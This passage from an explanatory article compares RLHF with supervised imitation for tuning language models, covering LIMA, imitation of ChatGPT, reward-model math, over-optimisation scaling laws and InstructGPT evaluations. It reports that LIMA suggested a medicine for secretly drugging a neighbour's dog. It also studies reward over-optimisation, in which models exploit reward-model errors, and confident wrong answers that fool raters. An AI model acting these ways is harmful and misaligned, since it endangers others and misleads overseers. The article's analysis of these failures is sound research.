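That is an impressive result for 1,000 examples, but the two models were built on different pretrained models. LLaMA may have been better or worse than OpenAI's base model on these prompts, so the result could overstate or understate what the examples achieved. Only a comparison with RLHF applied to the same LLaMA model could have shown what LIMA was missing.

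The comparison with Alpaca does hold the base model fixed, because Zhou and colleagues trained the same LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

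LIMA's main weakness was how often it failed badly. Of 50 answers that the researchers read closely, 25 were excellent and 6 did not follow the prompt. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user wanted an undetectable way to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a medicine. The researchers also warned that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. A model like this could do well in a preference test and still be unfit to launch, which is why Christiano's claims about quality and revenue can be considered separately.

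More examples of the right kind might have fixed some of these faults, since only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests. LIMA's training data originally contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 sample conversations, it failed on 1 of 46 turns.

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people, so a small number of examples should be enough. If the hypothesis is right, RLHF can do little that imitation cannot, at least on average, and any gain it brings in people's ratings may come largely from style.

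### Testing the hypothesis on mathematics

Lin and colleagues' count of changed tokens supported the hypothesis, but both their study and Zhou and colleagues' mostly tested open-ended requests, where style matters a lot. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested questions with definite answers. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. On new mathematics problems of the same type, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%.

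They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which version's answers were better, using the judging instructions from LIMA. It chose the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. Ranking by win rate would therefore have put the LIMA version far ahead, even though it gave only about a third as many correct answers. The judge's preferences matched accuracy better on questions that require combining several facts, where the task-trained version was more accurate (36% to 21%) and won more comparisons (57% to 20%).

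The researchers also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning mistakes kept falling with 1,000 examples and fell further with the full 7,500, and accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples. This is strong evidence against the idea that a handful of examples is enough for every task. It is weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because the extra practice may have made the model more reliable at using something it had already learned in pretraining.

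*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) mainly objects that the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics had assumed that a model which already "has" an ability should reach its best score after very little training. The paper instead proposes measuring how much extra information a pretrained model needs to reach a given score, and finds that a few kilobytes can be enough. Defined this way, the hypothesis still holds as a claim that the adjustment can be small, but it no longer implies that a developer can find the right adjustment with a few examples.

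### Chatbots that copied ChatGPT

ChatGPT gave developers a cheaper source of examples, because they could fine-tune an open model on its answers without hiring labelers. Alpaca's developers did this with output from an OpenAI model. Vicuna, another chatbot from early 2023, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. Its developers claimed that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. Many people in the industry concluded that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage.

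Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested that conclusion by building such copies. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their chats, along with some 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 from public chat servers. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this material. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

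Tests of factual knowledge had very different results. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to about 6,000 similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

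Training the models to imitate ChatGPT across many tasks made them less accurate, but training them to imitate it on one narrow task brought them much closer to ChatGPT's performance. Adding more conversations to the training data did not improve results on any of the benchmarks, but starting from a larger pretrained model did.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the pretrained LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. That is close to the 83% agreement between two answers from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improved on another, the best copy gave a confident, neatly organized answer that was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such an error, and the researchers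 had removed coding questions because the workers could not check the answers.

Gudibande and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's remaining lead mainly to its stronger pretrained model. Their results therefore aren't evidence that RLHF gives a model knowledge that imitation can't. They found that imitation worked very well for copying behaviour. The imitation models became less toxic as training went on, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. The researchers concluded that a developer with an equally good pretrained model could easily copy the behaviour of another developer's model without paying for annotations.

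### Preference training at second hand

ChatGPT had already been through RLHF when it wrote the answers these copies were trained on, so the copies do not prove that supervised learning can replace RLHF. OpenAI had paid people to compare responses, and those comparisons shaped the tone, structure and refusals that the copies learned, so the copies could be trained without collecting new comparisons.

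The copies give a developer deciding today whether to run PPO some reason to skip it, since they show that supervised training can reproduce much of a tuned model's behaviour. They are much weaker evidence for Christiano's claim. Without RLHF, there would have been no RLHF-trained ChatGPT to copy, and labelers would have had to write the examples without knowing which kind of answer users liked best.

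ShareGPT may have added a further round of selection, because people probably share the conversations that impressed them. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the outputs labelers rated for FeedME came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from pretrained models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, then FeedME passed on the effects of RLHF too.

LIMA is much less exposed to this problem because people wrote nearly all its examples. But its researchers wrote their own answers in the style of an AI assistant in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown people how an assistant sounds. The cleanest imitation baseline is the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained on their labelers' demonstrations before ChatGPT was released.

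### Imitation in 2025 and 2026

Imitation now often prepares a model for reinforcement learning. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates apps by looking at the screen. Each supervised example contains an instruction, the recent history, the current screen and the response to copy, which includes written reasoning and an action. This supervised stage uses the loss given above and is meant to produce a stable model that already uses the right format before reinforcement learning begins.

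*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that do research tasks, calls this a "cold start". According to the survey, records of experts solving such tasks take too much labour to collect at scale, so developers train on successful attempts by stronger models, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, or repeatedly on their own model's output. Imitation also remains a way to adapt a finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, recommends it for getting a desired style and content more reliably, although the company has closed its fine-tuning service to new users and is winding it down.

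Distillation, which is training on a stronger model's output, now passes on far more than style. Qin and Springenberg list results for R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and for a model trained to imitate 800,000 examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and the imitator scored 72.6%. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, at 71.5% to 62.1%. Much smaller datasets also help. In Qin and Springenberg's own experiment, plain supervised training on 1,000 worked solutions raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 26.7% to 56.7%.

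Gudibande and colleagues' pessimism about copying a stronger model's abilities therefore no longer holds for mathematics, at least when the examples spell out the reasoning and the pretrained model is strong. But the imitator still depends on a teacher, R1, whose reasoning came largely from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. R1's success is a reason to value reinforcement learning, but it is little evidence of what human comparisons add.

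## How RLHF works and why it might beat imitation

Imitation learning leaves bad responses out of the training set and treats the rest as equally good. RLHF scores each response, so the model learns from small differences in quality and can also learn from bad responses.

### From rankings to a score

Every pair of responses in one of Ouyang and colleagues' rankings has a winner, y_w, and a loser, y_l. The researchers made the reward model from a supervised model with 6 billion parameters. They replaced its last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for the whole response y to the prompt x. They then trained it with the pairwise logistic loss:

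loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ of the difference in scores is the probability that a labeler prefers y_w. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, with a gradient equal in size to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently have little effect.

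For a ranking of K responses, the loss is the average over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking have so much in common. Treating each ranking as one training example fixed this. It also saved computation, since the reward model processed each response once instead of once per comparison.

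A comparison doesn't record the labeler's reasons. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, perhaps for its accuracy, its caution or its length. The reward model can learn which of these matters only from many other comparisons.

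### The reinforcement learning step

This stage of InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human judgements. Starting from the SFT model, PPO adjusts the language model's parameters to maximize

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( p_θ(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) ]

E is the average over prompts and the current model's responses. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence of the trained model from the SFT model, so β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the SFT model. For the standard InstructGPT models, the objective had another term that rewarded predicting ordinary pretraining text, because PPO alone had lowered scores on some public language tests.

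To improve J, the algorithm first computes each response's advantage, A, which is its reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward. Ouyang and colleagues initialized this network from the reward model. The algorithm then changes the parameters in the direction that increases A × log p_θ(y | x). This is the supervised update for that response when A = 1, and it makes the response less probable when A is negative.

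PPO also limits the size of each update. For each token in a response, it divides the new probability by the probability before the update. Once this ratio leaves a narrow range around 1, moving it further away no longer improves the objective. This makes negative updates, which lower a response's probability, safer than reversing the sign of the supervised loss. The model also rarely samples a response that has become improbable, so PPO seldom lowers its probability further.

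### The optimum

If the model could represent any distribution, the one that maximizes J would be

p*(y | x) = p_SFT(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r, which gives r = β log(p* / p_SFT) + β log Z, and substitute the result into J. For a single prompt,

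J = β log Z(x) − β D_KL( p_θ ‖ p* )

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when p_θ equals p*, so J is highest there.

Suppose there are only three possible responses, with β = 1:

| Response | SFT probability | Reward | SFT probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
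| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, but the KL divergence also rises, to 0.32. Halving β changes the new probabilities to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. A very small β would put almost all the probability on C, while a very large one would leave the model almost unchanged.

The SFT probability still matters at the optimum. If the SFT model gives one response a billionth of the probability of another, the two become equally likely only if the first response's reward is about 21β higher. RLHF with a substantial penalty therefore mostly redistributes probability among responses that the SFT model might already have written, which fits OpenAI's description of the procedure as unlocking abilities. A real model has far too many possible responses to calculate Z, so developers use PPO to approximate the optimum from samples.

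### Proposed advantages over demonstrations

Judging answers is usually easier than writing them, and Liu and colleagues note that politeness, tone and creativity rarely have a single correct form that a labeler could demonstrate. But FeedME also uses people's judgement, without reinforcement learning. Ease of judging is therefore a reason to collect ratings or comparisons, though it doesn't help a developer much in deciding how to use them. People also judge badly when they can't check a claim, as Gudibande and colleagues found with the confident-sounding models they trained to imitate ChatGPT.

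RLHF also lets a model practise continuing its own text. During imitation learning, the model predicts each token from text a labeler wrote, but in use it has to continue from what it has written itself, including any mistakes. In robotics, this mismatch is a standard argument for letting a learner act for itself. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that the argument applies to language models, because a robot that drifts off course can steer back, while a language model normally can't delete a token. Their objection is weaker for models that reason at length before answering, since these can write a correction and continue.

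Another advantage is that RLHF penalizes the model for bad answers. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) explained this using learning theory in an online note. A careless teacher who only gives demonstrations can leave a student with a false rule by omitting the examples that would refute it. A student who can propose answers and hear which are wrong will discover the error if the teacher replies truthfully. In RLHF, however, the replies come from a reward model that is sometimes wrong. Learning from bad answers also does not require reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from rejected answers by training the language model on comparisons with a supervised-style loss and no separate reward model.

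The reward model scores whole responses, whereas the supervised loss penalizes every departure from the labeler's wording. Goldberg found this argument for RLHF intuitive but was not convinced it mattered much, since supervised training works well in practice. A drawback of scoring whole responses is that a single number for several hundred tokens doesn't show which sentence was good, so the algorithm has to work that out from many samples.

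### Learning to say "I don't know"

Goldberg was more persuaded by an argument about truthfulness. He credited it to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whose 2023 talk *RL and Truthfulness*, covered by The Decoder, discussed why models invent facts. Labelers cannot tell which facts the model has learned, so some of their demonstrations will contain facts it hasn't. Memorizing those answers is harmless, but a model that generalizes from them learns to make up plausible ones. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. When the model guesses, it will usually be wrong and score badly, so it can learn to answer only when it knows.

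Whether this works depends on the scores. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, so it should answer only when p is above 75%. If a wrong answer scored 0, it should always guess. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such fixed scores. If labelers can't check the facts, the reward model may learn to score a confident guess above "I don't know".

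Goldberg noted that reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it, so he suggested teaching the phrase with demonstrations first. He added that the model might then overuse it. Supervised training might also teach the model when to use the phrase. A developer could ask the model each question many times, find the questions it usually gets wrong, and write "I don't know" as the demonstration for those.

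The argument shows that a developer needs information about what this particular model has learned, which demonstrations written in advance don't contain, but it doesn't show that PPO is necessary. Goldberg defined reinforcement learning broadly enough to include any method that uses an external score, such as FeedME.

### How reinforcement learning can help without new information

The reward model gets all its information about human preferences from the comparisons, and its scores for new responses involve no new human judgements. According to the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. Training the language model directly on the comparisons should therefore work at least as well as training it through a reward model.

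Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and direct training on the comparisons produce the same model if the language model and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. This holds for any amount of data.

Their experiments did not match the theorem. They trained two versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. The first learned from the human comparisons with DPO. The second used the same DPO loss on new pairs of summaries. The current model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a training pair. Both versions had the same starting model and training settings, but the second did clearly better when GPT-4o judged the results. Because neither version used PPO, the experiment isolates the effect of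 scoring new samples.

The researchers then tested possible explanations. Differences in the penalty for drifting could not account for the whole gap, since both versions used the same penalty. If extra samples made training easier, adding more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the training set barely changed the result. Reward models did predict held-out preferences more accurately than language models trained directly on the comparisons. This suggested a partial explanation, but not why two models with the same starting point and data should differ.

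The favoured explanation is that judging a response is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a system can learn what counts as a good route from a few examples showing that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than others. To learn the route directly, it needs to know which way to turn at every point. Similarly, a few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn what makes a good summary but too few to learn how to write one. Reinforcement learning then searches for responses that satisfy the simpler rule. This search adds computation, which can make up for a shortage of data.

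If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and the researchers tested two such cases. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which makes writing about as simple as judging, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. In the second, the advantage vanished. Quality was measured by word overlap with a reference summary written by a person, so a judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

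Both results fit the prediction, although two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve. The evidence comes from one task, fairly small models and an AI judge. The explanation also implies that enough comparisons would close the gap, but the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points of win rate as the researchers increased the data up to the full dataset. They suggest that summarization needs far more comparisons than they had.

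### RLHF as a form of imitation

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They start with a model of the form p_SFT × exp(r) / Z, the optimum given above with β = 1, and train it to imitate the responses that people chose. The supervised loss for a chosen response is then −r(x, y_w) + log Z(x), plus a constant. Z is an average over everything the SFT model might write. If the chosen and rejected responses stand in for that whole range, with equal weight, the loss becomes

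−r(x, y_w) + log( e^r(x, y_w) + e^r(x, y_l) ) = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

This is exactly the loss used to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then copies the resulting distribution into a language model that can generate text directly.

With complete data and unlimited computing, supervised training on the chosen responses would reach the same result as reinforcement learning. With less of either, the two methods make different errors because they minimize KL divergences that run in opposite directions. Supervised training minimizes D_KL(data ‖ model), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something in the data. The model therefore spreads its probability widely, covering even rare, mediocre answers. Reinforcement learning minimizes D_KL(model ‖ target), which is large if the model writes things that are improbable under the target. The model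 can ignore some good answers as long as it avoids bad ones, so it concentrates on a few kinds of response that score well. This is usually an advantage for a chatbot that gives each user one answer, but it can reduce variety.

The equivalence is loose because it treats two responses as a very crude substitute for everything a model might write. The loss also includes a rejected response, which supervised training on demonstrations never uses. Since "imitation" in this sense includes learning from comparisons, the result is not evidence that demonstrations alone would have been enough. Like Swamy and colleagues' theorem, it suggests that any advantage of RLHF comes from limited data and imperfect training, so the size of that advantage has to be measured.

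### Forgetting

Reinforcement learning may also disturb a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of versions, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the supervised ones lost much more, especially after training on mathematics.

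The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. A smaller experiment helps explain why. The researchers trained a simple network to answer with any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Many ways of answering are then fully correct. Reinforcement learning starts from the network's own guesses and removes the wrong ones, so it tends to find a solution near the original network. Supervised training can move the network much further away, depending on the labels. When the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original guesses and used those for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

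They also tested four methods on the science questions to separate the effects of two features of reinforcement learning: training on the model's own output and penalizing bad answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with new samples throughout, preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers from another model, but no fresh samples from the model itself, caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. Since the model's own output mattered here and the penalties did not, repeatedly training a model on its own best outputs might bring much of the same benefit.

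The rewards in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments came from checking whether answers were correct, so the results apply more directly to RLVR than to RLHF. In RLHF, a reward model can give high scores to responses very unlike anything the original model would produce. InstructGPT needed its extra pretraining term because PPO had made it worse at some tasks.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want. As training raises its score, the language model increasingly produces responses that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, a problem called over-optimisation.

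Measuring this with people would require a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in their place and treated its score as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and used PPO to optimize a language model against them. The true score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed

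R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). According to the formula, the whole gain has gone by the time d is 2.7 times as large, though the researchers did not expect the formula to hold very close to d = 0.

Random error in the reward model explains part of the problem. If half the variation in its scores is noise, choosing responses that score one point higher improves their quality by only half a point on average. But well-behaved noise would only slow the improvement. Since quality actually falls, something else must also be happening. For instance, the model may be finding unusual responses on which the reward model is badly wrong.

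Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty in the PPO objective had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

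Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given number of comparisons allows a developer to go. In their theoretical model, the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as

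√min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. While K is below log M, moving further from the starting model can still help. Beyond that, the shortage of comparisons is the limit, and further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The developer can then improve the result by collecting more comparisons, but each tenfold increase brings slightly less than the one before.

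They tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons and used 8,192 responses to each test prompt. The best true score grew about as slowly as predicted. A formula based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well in several cases, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

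Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that the original model had written, rather than training it with PPO. In one test, they did this with the exponential formula for the optimum. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a reward model in place of human labelers. Real labelers disagree with one another and can be fooled in ways that a fixed reward model can't, so the safe amount of optimization may be quite different in practice.

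## Head-to-head tests of preference training against imitation

If RLHF's advantage comes from limited data and imperfect training, theory alone can't show how large it is. In two studies, published in 2020 and 2022, OpenAI trained the same pretrained models with imitation and with RLHF, and people clearly preferred the RLHF models' responses. However, the RLHF models learned from human judgements that the imitation models never received, so later experiments gave both methods a fixed budget for human data.

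### Summaries of Reddit posts

Christiano led the earlier project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). It used posts from Reddit, where people often end a long post with their own short summary. The researchers filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and trained supervised models to imitate these summaries.

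For RLHF, contractors compared pairs of summaries of the same post, drawn from sources including Reddit users, the supervised models and earlier RLHF models. A reward model learned from about 65,000 of these comparisons, and PPO then trained supervised models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, using its scores as the reward.

In the final test, labelers compared each model's summaries with ones that Reddit users had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The larger RLHF model reached roughly 70%. Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7, and gave the top score to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users.

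The supervised result is about what one would expect, since a larger model trained to imitate Reddit users mostly imitates them more closely. The RLHF models were not limited by the quality of the users' writing.

Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF and supervised models, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. With length controlled for, the larger RLHF model's summaries still won about 65% of comparisons with summaries by Reddit users. The reward model may have encouraged the extra length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

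The advantage also carried over to news articles, which neither kind of Reddit-trained model had been trained to summarise. The larger RLHF model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long. The supervised Reddit models did significantly worse. The RLHF models had apparently learned something about good summaries in general from the comparisons.

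The supervised models had about 117,000 demonstrations, more than the number of comparisons. But Reddit users wrote those demonstrations for other readers, without seeing the instructions that OpenAI gave its labelers. So only the comparisons contained information about the standard used in the final test.

A fairer baseline would have imitated summaries that the labelers wrote to the same instructions. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said they could not afford to collect one. The comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labelers' time. Their experiment is strong evidence that RLHF beats imitating whatever text is available, but it does not show how well imitation would do with demonstrations written for the purpose.

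Over-optimization was a problem here too. Under heavy optimization, an early reward model eventually gave higher scores to outputs that labelers liked less. The researchers found where this began by asking labelers to judge models trained with different KL penalties.

### InstructGPT's win rates

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same stages to the much broader range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent, and this time the labelers wrote the demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose people who recognized sensitive content, wrote good answers to difficult prompts and ranked responses much as the researchers did.

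The table shows how often labelers preferred InstructGPT in direct comparisons. All the models have 175 billion parameters. T0, like FLAN, is a collection of public tasks.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 trained on labelers' demonstrations | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

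The study is best known for finding that labelers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That result shows how much tuning can achieve compared with size, but only the 73.4% in the third row compares RLHF with imitation of the labelers.

Imitation depends heavily on its examples. FLAN and T0 were each trained on about a million examples, yet both lost to the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can mark easily, such as classification and short questions with known answers. These tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

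### Why the win rates do not chain together

Ouyang and colleagues ranked InstructGPT first, followed by the supervised model, few-shot GPT-3 and GPT-3. The win rates seem to contradict this ranking, because InstructGPT beat few-shot GPT-3 slightly less often than it beat the supervised model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which infers scores from win rates, InstructGPT led few-shot GPT-3 by 0.90 and the supervised model by 1.02, so few-shot GPT-3 should beat the supervised model about 53% of the time.

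Sampling error could explain a reversal that small. If InstructGPT's true win rates were 75% against the few-shot model and 71.4% against the supervised model, both within the stated margins, the calculation would put the supervised model ahead of the few-shot model by about 55% to 45%.

The supervised model's real lead may have been larger, however. Labelers rated the FLAN model about as highly as few-shot GPT-3, and the FLAN model won only 29.8% of its comparisons with the supervised model. Win rates can hide a lead of that size because they record how often a model wins and ignore by how much. Suppose labelers ranked the three models' answers to 100 prompts as follows (the numbers are invented):

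| Number of prompts | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | RLHF | Supervised | Few-shot |
| 27 | Few-shot | Supervised | RLHF |
| 2 | Few-shot | RLHF | Supervised |

The RLHF model beats the supervised model on 73 prompts and the few-shot model on 71, close to the real figures. But the supervised model beats the few-shot model on 71 prompts, while the real figure is 47. On most prompts, both weaker models lose to the RLHF model, and the few-shot model's larger deficit doesn't lead to any extra losses. On most of the others, the RLHF model gives a poor answer and loses to both.

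The Bradley-Terry model rules out this pattern because it assumes that each result depends only on chance and a fixed score for each model. T0 provides another check. It won 26.8% of its comparisons with the supervised model, which implies under Bradley-Terry that InstructGPT should beat T0 about 88% of the time. InstructGPT won 79%, a shortfall similar to the one for FLAN.

Ranking the supervised and few-shot models therefore requires comparing them directly. Ouyang and colleagues compared the other models with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model in their main evaluation, and the few-shot model did worse than the supervised one.

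### How fair was the InstructGPT comparison?

Both methods began with GPT-3, but they learned from different kinds of prompts. The table shows the number of training prompts from each source.

| Training data | Written by labelers | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Prompts for PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, though not from any who had contributed training data. The supervised model had therefore been trained on few requests like those in the test, while InstructGPT had been trained on tens of thousands. The labelers' prompts were also less varied than one would expect from their number, because OpenAI had often made several training examples from a single instruction by changing the sample questions and answers that came with it.

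The demonstrations were also short. The median answer was 18 tokens long for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. A model trained mostly on answers to the labelers' prompts could easily learn to be too brief for a customer who wanted a story or an advertisement. Ouyang and colleagues thought the supervised model might also be writing very short or degenerate responses in their toxicity test.

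These differences favour RLHF, so the 73.4% figure probably overstates how much comparisons would add to an equally well-chosen set of demonstrations. The researchers did not train GPT-3 on an equally costly set of answers to customers' prompts, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

The baselines also benefited somewhat from the human comparisons, because the researchers used the reward model to select among their versions and prompts. They trained the supervised model for 16 passes through the data and chose the final version by its reward-model score, which matched human preferences better than the supervised loss did. They also used reward-model scores to choose between versions of the FLAN and T0 models. For GPT-3's few-shot prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the prompt with the highest score. The researchers chose the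 final versions of the RLHF models by direct human ratings.

InstructGPT's PPO training started from a different model than the supervised baseline, one trained for only two passes through the demonstrations with some pretraining text mixed in. This difference probably matters little, since the researchers tried several starting models and the choice hardly affected the ratings after PPO.

InstructGPT learned more than the tastes of particular labelers. The researchers tested the language models with new labelers. They also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. But all the labelers worked from OpenAI's instructions, and most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Other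 people could have judged the two models differently.

### Made-up facts, truthfulness and toxicity

The behavioural tests are less favourable to RLHF than the win rates. InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in several ways, but often the supervised model had already improved as much or more. OpenAI published these figures with its January 2022 announcement:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
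|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with made-up facts | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

The rate of made-up facts comes from tasks such as summarization, where the response should contain only information from the supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues reported 21% for InstructGPT, which may differ from the other figure because they pooled models of different sizes. By either figure, the supervised model made up facts less than half as often as InstructGPT. This may be partly because its answers were shorter, which gave it fewer chances to add something. Such tasks were also more common among the demonstration prompts (27%) than among the ranking prompts (19%).

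Truthfulness is the clearest behavioural gain over imitation. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions (such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack), InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as either of the other models.

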